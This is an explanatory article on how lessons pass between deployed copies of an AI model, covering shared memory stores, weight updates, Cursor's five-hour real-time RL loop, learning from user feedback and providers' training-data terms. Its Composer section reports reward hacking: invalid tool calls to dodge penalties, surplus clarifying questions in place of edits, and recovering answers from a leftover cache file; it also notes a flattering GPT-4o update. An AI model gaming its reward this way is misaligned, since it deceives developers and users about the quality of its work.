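# Sharing learned experience across many deployed copies of one AI model

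## What does it mean for copies of one AI to share what they learn?

A company that offers an AI model such as Claude or GPT runs thousands or millions of copies of it at the same time. One copy may be repairing a billing program while another answers a nurse's question about dosage. Each comes across things that could help the others, such as a fix for a bug or a source that turned out to be wrong. Sharing learned experience means that what one copy learns changes how other copies do later tasks. Present-day models do not do this on their own. People have to build ways to pass on the lessons, and these methods differ a great deal in which copies they reach and how easily anyone can reverse a mistake.

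### Weights, copies and contexts

The AI behind today's chatbots and coding assistants is a neural network, made up of layers of connected, simple calculating units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights. When the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights so that it does better. The model's ability to handle dates or invoices therefore comes from the final values of its weights, not from rules written by an engineer.

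Most of that adjustment happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology images or transcripts of well-handled support calls. This changes the weights slightly and makes the model better at that kind of work.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model doesn't need a correct answer to imitate. If the task is to write a computer program, the check can simply be whether the program passes its tests.

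When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint and puts it into service. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, with its own input and task. All the copies in use at a given time make up the fleet. Copies can share one set of weights, which is loaded onto a group of chips and used for many sessions at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that running a model like DeepSeek V3 leaves computing power idle unless more than 2,400 pieces of text are in progress on the same weights.

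Each copy differs from the others in its context, which is the text and data available to it during a session, such as the user's messages, the files it has opened and the output of programs it has run. Using the model adds to the context but doesn't change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that a user who praises a good answer doesn't change them either. When the session ends, the context is lost unless someone has arranged to save it. The next copy starts from the same weights with a fresh context, so it behaves as if the earlier session had never happened.

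This forgetting lets a designer reason about safety one session at a time, because a false belief or a planted instruction disappears along with everything else, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents*. Developers also have reasons to keep weights frozen while a model is in service. New training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model that adjusted itself after every conversation would be open to anyone who wanted to teach it something vile. Weights change in steps, when a developer trains and releases a new checkpoint. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who keep large models current through continual fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training, so Transformer goes too far in writing that an update means retraining the model on everything it already learned.

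### Three places for a lesson

A lesson can stay in one copy's context, go into a shared store (a database or set of files outside the model that many copies can read and write), or enter the weights. Surveys of AI memory draw much the same lines: *AI Meets Brain* (2025) and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) both separate weights, context and external storage. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the working loop of an agent, a model with tools that acts over many steps, as two equations:

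$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and has goals $g_t$. The function $R$ retrieves the parts of the memory $M_t$ that are relevant to the input, and the model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, produces the action $a_t$. The function $U$ then updates the memory using the action, the response $o_t$ from the outside world and any score $r_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no subscript $t$ because they stay fixed while the agent works, so only $M$ carries anything forward. Du also counts text held in the context as memory. Sharing depends on whether $M$ sits inside one session or in a store that other sessions can open. With a shared store, many copies use the same $M$. Changing $\theta$ changes $\pi$ for every copy that runs those weights.

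In an invented example, a wholesaler uses copies of a coding agent to maintain its ordering software. On Monday one copy writes a program that sends orders to a supplier, and the supplier's system rejects all of them with the message "invalid request". After forty minutes of trial and error, the copy finds that the orders failed because the program wrote dates in the form 07/12/2026 instead of 2026-12-07, which the system accepts.

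If the lesson stays in the context, that copy should write its dates correctly until the session ends, but in a long session it may not. The agent's software condenses older text to make room, and Du warns that rare details tend to drop out after a few rounds of summary. On Tuesday, a different copy working for the same wholesaler on the same supplier also loses forty minutes to the same problem.

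Suppose instead that Monday's copy adds a line to a shared file saying that this supplier accepts dates only as year-month-day. Tuesday's copy reads the file and places the order successfully on the first attempt. A copy already at work on Monday afternoon could learn this within minutes if it rereads the file. Copies without access to the file learn nothing. Even those with access may not benefit, since Du observes that agents sometimes ignore a record they have retrieved or apply it inconsistently. But when the supplier replaces its system in the spring, an employee can correct the line.

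Sharing through the weights takes longer. The wholesaler would have to let the developer train on the session, and the developer would have to include it in a training run and later release a new checkpoint. Every copy running that checkpoint, at any company, could in principle have learned about the supplier's dates, but one session among millions would probably leave little trace of a single supplier. Training is better suited to what many such sessions have in common, such as the habit of trying another date format early when a system rejects an order without giving a reason. That habit would help a copy in a hospital that has never dealt with the supplier.

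Some experimental evidence supports dividing lessons up this way. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports on training a user's memories into a model's weights. The trained model did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and failed to detect when a fact had never been in its records. The paper proposes training recurring or widely shared knowledge into the weights and keeping a text store for what is recent or absent from the weights. The experiments covered individual users' memories, not a fleet's, so they bear on the wholesaler's case only indirectly.

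Patel argues that some lessons can't be written down at all, and gives the example of a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries once, writes notes for the next and leaves. However long the line, no set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt. The comparison somewhat understates how much notes can help a model, because a model already has a great deal of skill in its weights and the students have none. Still, the date format fits in one sentence, while it may not be possible to write down a feel for which of a thousand failing tests to look at first.

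| Where the lesson lives | Who receives it | How soon | Can a person read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The one copy in that session | At once | Yes, as text, while the session or a saved record of it lasts | End the session |
| Shared store | Every copy with access that looks the lesson up | From the next time a copy reads the store | Yes | Edit or delete the entry, or restore an earlier version; summaries and actions that drew on it remain |
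| Weights | Every copy that runs the new checkpoint | After the developer trains and releases that checkpoint | No; people can only test behaviour | Return to an older checkpoint, which also drops its other improvements, or train again |

The last two columns matter most when a lesson is wrong. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, describes external stores as a layer outside the weights that can be inspected and updated, and some commercial products keep a version history for each entry. Nothing comparable exists for weights. Du asks where in the weights a user's birthday would be. Ding and colleagues found no system among those they reviewed that could trace a behaviour to the weight update that caused it and reverse only that update.

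Deleting a record from a store leaves its influence in any summary that a copy has already made from it. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues catalogued offer any way to roll back.

The boundary between context and weights is also less sharp in research than in products. TMEM, a system in the same survey, adjusts a small set of added weights during a session. What it learns is then stored in weights, but other copies don't get it unless an operator loads the same added weights for them.

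### Who shares with whom

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn at different levels, from a team of five to the AI company's whole customer base. The narrowest level that involves more than one worker is the project, such as all the copies that work on a wholesaler's ordering software. The next level is the organisation, which also includes the copies that the wholesaler's accounts department uses. The widest level is everyone who uses the model.

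Claude Code, a coding agent, implements the narrower levels of sharing with plain text files. According to Anthropic, which makes it, a project's instruction file is shared with everyone who works on the project, an administrator can install another for the whole organisation, and each user can keep a personal one. The notes that Claude writes for itself stay on one machine, so the copies that two colleagues run on the same project don't have access to each other's notes unless somebody moves them.

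The right level of sharing depends on the lesson. The supplier's date format is useful across the wholesaler's whole business, so a project file is too narrow for it. Sharing it with every user of the model would help almost nobody and would reveal whom the wholesaler buys from. In Du's account, software for groups of agents has mostly either shared all memory, which leaks private information, or given each agent its own store, which stops agents from sharing knowledge. Products have begun to offer options in between. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests separate stores for each user, team or project, with shared reference material that copies can read but not change.

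Where learning is kept does not determine how widely it is shared. A store can serve a single user or a large company, and a company can fine-tune a model's weights for use only by its own copies.

### Copies on different checkpoints

Training a lesson into the weights once gives it to every copy that runs the resulting checkpoint, but a large share of a developer's customers may be using other checkpoints.

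Anthropic never changes the weights behind an existing model name. It releases improved versions under new names, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains, and a customer who keeps requesting the old name gets the old weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 17 active models in November 2026. Some differ in size and purpose, but many are successive releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a checkpoint from September 2025, had a retirement date of 30 November 2026, so a customer could run copies of it for fourteen months without the lessons Anthropic trained into later models.

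Other companies let customers choose whether to receive model updates automatically. OpenAI offers a name, chat-latest, that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT, though its *Changelog* recommends the GPT-6.2 models for business software. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lets a customer start with a particular version and have it update automatically, according to its *Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models model versions*. Customers have a good reason to keep the version they have, because a new checkpoint can behave differently in ways that break a product they have already tested.

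Customised versions fall further behind. A common way to make one is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The adapter fits the exact weights it was trained on, so when the developer releases a better base model, the owner has to redo the customisation or stay on the old base. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, compares this burden to carrying private changes to someone else's software through every new release. Some customised copies will therefore be old. Microsoft, for example, plans to let customers run fine-tuned versions of an August 2024 release of GPT-4o until the end of March 2027.

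What a company trains into its own version also does not flow back to the main model. Patel distinguishes updating one customer's weights from merging many customers' diverging versions into one, and expects merging to be harder, though solvable in time.

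## How does experience from users get into the weights that every copy runs?

The developer of an AI model can train it on what happened in customers' sessions and release the updated model to every customer. If the new version works better, more people use it, and their sessions provide training data for the next version. This loop is usually called the deployment flywheel.

Suppose a copy of a coding agent writes a program for an employee at the wholesaler. Where the contract allows it, the developer's software records the session, including what the employee does next. Another program turns her reaction into a training signal, perhaps a reward of 1 if she keeps the code and −1 if she deletes it or complains. A training algorithm uses this signal and those from many other sessions to adjust the weights. The developer then tests the new checkpoint and, if it does no worse than the old one,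 releases it to every copy. Turning a reaction into a signal is the easiest step to get wrong, because the developer wants to know whether the program was good but only has evidence of how one person responded.

Developers can train a model on user sessions in a slow loop or a fast one. In a slow loop, the developer stores sessions for months and uses a selection of them to train the next model. This gives staff time to remove spam, private details and bad examples, but users live with the old model's faults until the next release. In a fast loop, the developer retrains the model now in service and replaces it within hours. Collecting training data from users predates today's agents. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 partly to collect conversations and ratings for training later versions.

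### A new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, described a fast loop it used to train Composer, its own coding model. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users are much harder to simulate than computers. They wanted data from real sessions so that they wouldn't have to guess how users would behave.

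Cursor's software records how users respond to the agent in the editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint and condenses the responses into rewards. The training algorithm uses these rewards to update all the model's weights. Before releasing the new checkpoint, Cursor runs it through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether anything important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, its code-completion feature.

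The short cycle also keeps the training data on-policy, meaning that the data comes from the model being trained. Suppose last week's checkpoint often forgot to close files and users complained, but this week's checkpoint seldom forgets. Training on the old complaints pushes the weights further from a mistake the model now rarely makes, and may damage something useful. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training more likely to strengthen a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. They also find the signal so noisy, even with fresh data, that each update needs a large batch.

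A small experiment supports the worry about old data. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The system reused each recorded session until the model had been updated a set number of times since the recording. With a standard RL algorithm, results improved as this limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Some reuse therefore helps when sessions are scarce, though Cursor is unlikely to be short of them.

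Cursor tested whether real-time RL helped users by running A/B tests, which compare groups of users who receive different versions. The tests covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes, test lengths or margins of error. They also don't say whether 2.28% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. Edits that survive and users who don't complain are probably close to what the reward measures, so the tests partly check whether training raised the reward. Still, unlike any benchmark, the tests involved people doing their own work.

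### How Composer earned reward without helping

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in detail.

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and a tool rejects the call if it is invalid. Cursor's software originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call, so they never received a negative reward. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call therefore avoided the penalty that a real attempt would probably have received, and training made invalid calls more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

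In the other case, Composer learned during training to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose reward while a question could not. Some of this shift was welcome, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, and without a correction the share of replies containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share settled.

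Release tests could easily have missed the broken calls, because a copy that breaks a call on a task it would have failed anyway gets the same test score as before.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, which failed in both of their cases. Cheating can also be caught in simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post about a later model, staff used automated monitoring to catch the model exploiting leftovers in simulated coding tasks. In one task, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted, and it recovered part of the answer from a forgotten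 cache file.

Longer jobs will change the feedback available for training. Users now react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day may get one verdict on everything it did. Jackson and colleagues expect such verdicts to be rarer but clearer. Even so, a single score for hours of work makes it hard to tell which step to change.

### Learning from what users write

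A user who writes "the dates are in the wrong form" gives the developer more information than a reward of −1 does. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on the message itself. A model can often correct its answer after reading a complaint, and the method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to give the corrected answer without seeing the complaint.

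They take a logged conversation $x$, the answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The model computes how likely it would be to write each token of the answer, given only the conversation. It then computes this again with the user's message added to the prompt as a hint. If the first probability for token number $i$ is $p_i$ and the second is $q_i$, the training signal for that token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

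The signal is negative if the user's message makes the token look like a mistake and positive if the message supports it.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. When the model answers yes and adds that water is wet, the user objects. With the objection in the prompt, everything after "yes" becomes less likely. If the probability of the comma after "yes" fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its training signal would be $\log 0.1$, about −2.3, and training would make a comma less likely there next time.

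The same idea can be written as a distance for training to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The bar marks the version of the model that has seen the user's message. The algorithm holds this version fixed during each update. Training changes the weights until the model answers without the message as it would have answered with it. Nobody has to write a correct answer or assign a score. If the user changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities hardly differ, so the weights barely change.

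Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which gave about 50,000 pairs, each made up of an answer and the reply to it. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval tests whether the model follows checkable instructions. The last column covers hard maths and coding questions from ArenaHard-v2. Scores are percentages from before and after training.

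| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after imitation training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the smallest Qwen model, which made a large gain, got worse at maths and coding. The setting was unfavourable, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, making the data off-policy for all four models. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, which keeps about 3% of its source. When trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and lost 0.6 points in maths and coding. The gains clearly came from the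 users' replies, since training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Fallah and colleagues also tried self-distillation in their rule-keeping test. The trained model resisted 75.2% of attacks, compared with 49.0% for the best method that used only scores and 27.2% for the untrained model. Cursor built a related technique into Composer 2.5. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a list of the available tools at that point in the session as a hint. It then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves more as it would have with the hint.

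Self-distillation can also be fast. In a simulation with one user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. This speed is useful if the weights serve one person, but it is also a hazard if many copies share them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

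### From many sessions to one set of lessons

A reply concerns a single answer, but some lessons only become visible across many sessions. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model write down such lessons and then train them into its weights.

The model works on tasks and the software records what happened. The same model then reads the records one at a time, along with the lessons it has drawn so far, and adds new ones to the list. The researchers repeat this ten times with different random choices, which gives ten lists. For the training step they take a second batch of recorded sessions and cut each one off just before one of the model's turns. The model continues without any lessons in its context, while a frozen copy that has a list in its context supplies the probabilities to aim for:

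$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,e,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished session, $e$ is a randomly chosen list of lessons, $y$ is the model's continuation, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such draws. The formula is almost the same as the one for learning from replies, except that the list replaces the user's message, and after training the model no longer needs the list.

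The developer needs only the records, not access to the customer's computers, and no one has to define a reward. The model writes the lessons as text before they enter the weights, so a person could in principle read the list and delete a bad one, though Dong and colleagues left the lists unedited.

They tested the method on two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the model must cross a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box to a target. A version of Qwen3-4B solved 7.5% of Sokoban puzzles at first. With raw records of earlier games in its context it solved 10.9%, and with extracted lessons 18.2%. After training on the lessons it solved 21.4%, but after training on the raw records it solved only 7.8%.

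The source of the lessons mattered too. On Frozen Lake, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were too advanced for the smaller one. This single comparison in one toy game gives a reason to doubt that lessons from one model can simply be trained into the weights of another.

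Performance kept rising over repeated rounds, and by the third round the model's replies on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. The model also kept nearly all its skill at following unrelated instructions, but it lost some of that skill when the researchers instead trained it on answers written by the copy that had the lessons, which is again the problem with off-policy data. The experiments did not involve real customers, whose sessions are longer and less consistent than a game on a nine-square grid.

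### Why learning from users can make a model worse

Even good feedback does harm if training applies it too widely. In one message, a user may correct a fact, ask for a cooking analogy and request a poem. Every good answer to the original question needs the right fact. The cooking analogy suits this user, and the poem has nothing to do with the earlier answer. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of each message into these three groups, which they call Fix, Spec and Null.

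The method trains two LoRA adapters on top of frozen weights. The Generalist learns from Fix parts by self-distillation, with an extra term that keeps it close to its original behaviour. The Specialist learns from Spec parts. It reviews the Generalist's draft and either leaves it unchanged or recommends a change that suits the task. Neither adapter learns from Null parts.

Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the parts of real users' feedback as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. If that sorting is roughly right, a loop that trains every remark into the model's default behaviour would mostly train in things that don't belong there. On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, the selective method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached 49.6. Sending Fix and Spec parts through the same adapter lowered the score of a second model,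 Ministral3-14B, from 53.2 to 51.1.

Teaching the Specialist when to do nothing mattered even more. Without examples of drafts it should leave alone, Ministral3-14B's IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, which shows the harm of applying lessons too broadly. Li and colleagues ran only two rounds of training, and scores were still rising after the second, so their results don't show what happens over months.

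Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small Qwen3 models for up to a simulated year. Each model handled 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 such "lives" with different judges. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where an exam on unfamiliar tasks was scored out of 100.

When its work was judged against the true outcome, the model rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. One such life lasted a year and ended at 61. Models that judged their own work learned almost as fast, averaging 55 on day 7, but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model also see the user's words didn't prevent the decline. Five lives with this added information peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

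Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate frozen model that read only the request and the user's reaction. This judge often scored politeness as approval. In one case, the model bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who wrote "thank you so much for trying" and left, and the judge gave full marks. Three of five lives collapsed after training on one to three of these polite failures on the first night.

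An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were wrong. The judge was accepting only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome determined which lessons were accepted. Kongsilp hasn't established whether having so few lessons caused the decline, and some earlier lives had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

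Sometimes the user can't know the outcome. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, success depends on a database that the customer never sees. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for jobs it had failed, and 80% of the lessons the judge accepted came from failures. The larger of the two models completed 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Even when it trained only on true successes, it fell to 13%, perhaps because nearly three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and it improved at those while getting worse at the rest.

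Across 97 of the WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the lives started at the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3.

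These were tiny models, and in WebShop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. Each also learned alone, from a handful of lessons a night. In a loop like Cursor's, one misread thank-you would have almost no effect among billions of tokens. But politeness is common and biases every reading in the same direction, so a bigger batch won't average it out. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a purchase or editing a draft, because politeness doesn't distort actions. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code is one such signal, though code with a hidden flaw can also stay for a long time.

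### When users choose the training data without knowing it

Users can shape the next model even if the developer records nothing. People ask a model for a solution, keep the good ones and publish them. The developer later collects text from the web, including those solutions, and trains a new model on it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that this process is a form of reinforcement learning in which the choice to publish acts as the reward.

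Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if someone publishes the answer $y$ to the request $x$, and 0 if not. A basic RL algorithm called REINFORCE raises the average reward $J$ by moving the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely. Unpublished answers have $R = 0$ and drop out, leaving the average push towards the published answers. Ordinary imitation training on the published answers moves the weights in the same direction and differs only in the size of the step. The proof extends to text from earlier generations of the model, whose answers are weighted differently in the sum.

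To see how strong the effect could be, Corrêa and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a thousand planning puzzles in each of three domains. A program stood in for the users and kept only valid solutions, choosing the shortest when a puzzle had several. The researchers trained the next generation of the model on these solutions and those kept from earlier rounds, and repeated the process five times. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved over three runs.

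| Domain | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers (planning work for Mars robots) | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 96.6 |

Most of the improvement came from selecting which answers to train on. When the researchers trained on all the Blocksworld answers, right or wrong, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 puzzles, although it had 4,017 training examples and the selected run had 356. The models practised on the test puzzles, so the scores don't measure skill on new ones. But the later generations solved many puzzles that the original could not. Their Blocksworld plans ran up to about 35 steps, while the original had mostly stopped at 20.

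Nobody knows exactly what the public rewards, unlike the program, which rewarded correct plans. People also post an answer because it is funny or flatters the person who asked. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, but they didn't test this. Their experiment shows only that selection can be powerful when it is accurate.

### What developers disclose

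Corrêa and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on web text that included the output of earlier models, but they don't estimate how much. User ratings are a more direct route. In 2025, OpenAI said that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to an overly flattering update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew.

Cursor has published the length of its cycle, three test results and two failures, which is enough to show how a fast loop works. It hasn't published the reward formula, or how many released checkpoints had the broken calls or the surplus questions. Its May 2026 post on Composer 2.5 describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version, and doesn't mention real-time RL. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). It is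 unclear whether users' sessions still produce a new checkpoint every few hours.

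## Whose experience may be pooled, and who decides?

Cursor and other developers can train only on sessions that their users let them use. When one of the wholesaler's copies finds out why a supplier rejects the wholesaler's orders, the session record may also contain the supplier's prices, the names of the supplier's staff and the wholesaler's code. Processing this information on its computers does not by itself give the provider the right to train on it.

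For a business customer, the contract usually settles whether experience may be pooled. European data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides what personal data is for, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. On its Claude for Work plans, Anthropic is the processor and the customer is the controller, so Anthropic can't decide by itself to train on the data. The customer may not be free to agree either. An organisation that shares its traffic with OpenAI has to confirm that it holds the necessary permissions, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The wholesaler would have to check what it had promised its supplier and consider trade secrets, which the law generally protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

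Some software contracts give the vendor much broader rights over data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) cites an analysis published by Stanford Law School, in which 92% of AI contracts claimed rights over data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%. Those rights don't necessarily include training, but a clause that lets a vendor "improve" its product can be read to allow it. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its privacy terms to permit training.

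### What five providers' terms allow

The main providers treat individuals and organisations differently. The table compares their default terms, as stated in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Cursor's *Privacy and data* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and Copilot is its coding assistant.

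| Provider | May it train on individuals' sessions? | May it train on organisations' sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's training setting allows it | No, unless the organisation opts in or someone sends feedback |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | No, unless the organisation gives permission |
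| Cursor | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | No, while Privacy Mode is on, as it is by default for teams |
| GitHub | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide whether Anthropic could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps users' data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse. It presents the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on data from people who switched the setting on. The distinction matters because many people never change a default setting. Anthropic kept the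 setting when it revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

A user who changes her mind can stop future training on her data, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models Anthropic has already trained and in any training run that has started.

Feedback is a common exception to opt-outs. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic applies a similar rule even to business customers, though the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can remove the feedback buttons. A Google user who sends feedback with Keep activity off also shares the last 24 hours of chats. The exception covers conversations in which somebody has marked an answer as good or bad, which are especially useful for training.

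Google may keep a Gemini chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it, even if the user later deletes it. No Gemini setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code of people with Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. It doesn't train on private code in storage, but Copilot reads parts of that code while its owner works, and those parts can be used for training. In Europe and the UK, both GitHub and Google rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company proceed without consent unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. Some employers have responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars people at the university from using a personal Copilot plan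 on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

These defaults skew what a developer can learn from. A hospital or bank on a business plan contributes nothing unless it opts in, while a student working on a hobby project may contribute every session. Cursor's five-hour loop had the same bias if its teams left Privacy Mode on. A developer can add professional work to the data by collecting sessions from its own staff. GitHub trained on sessions from Microsoft employees and reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages, though it gives no figures.

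### How private text gets out of shared weights

Permission matters partly because training can store private details as well as general lessons. A language model learns by raising the probability of the text it trains on. No general rule predicts a phone number or a password, so the model can only get better at predicting one by storing it in its weights, which researchers call memorisation. Anyone who can use the model may then be able to extract the text, for example by typing the words that came before it in the training data.

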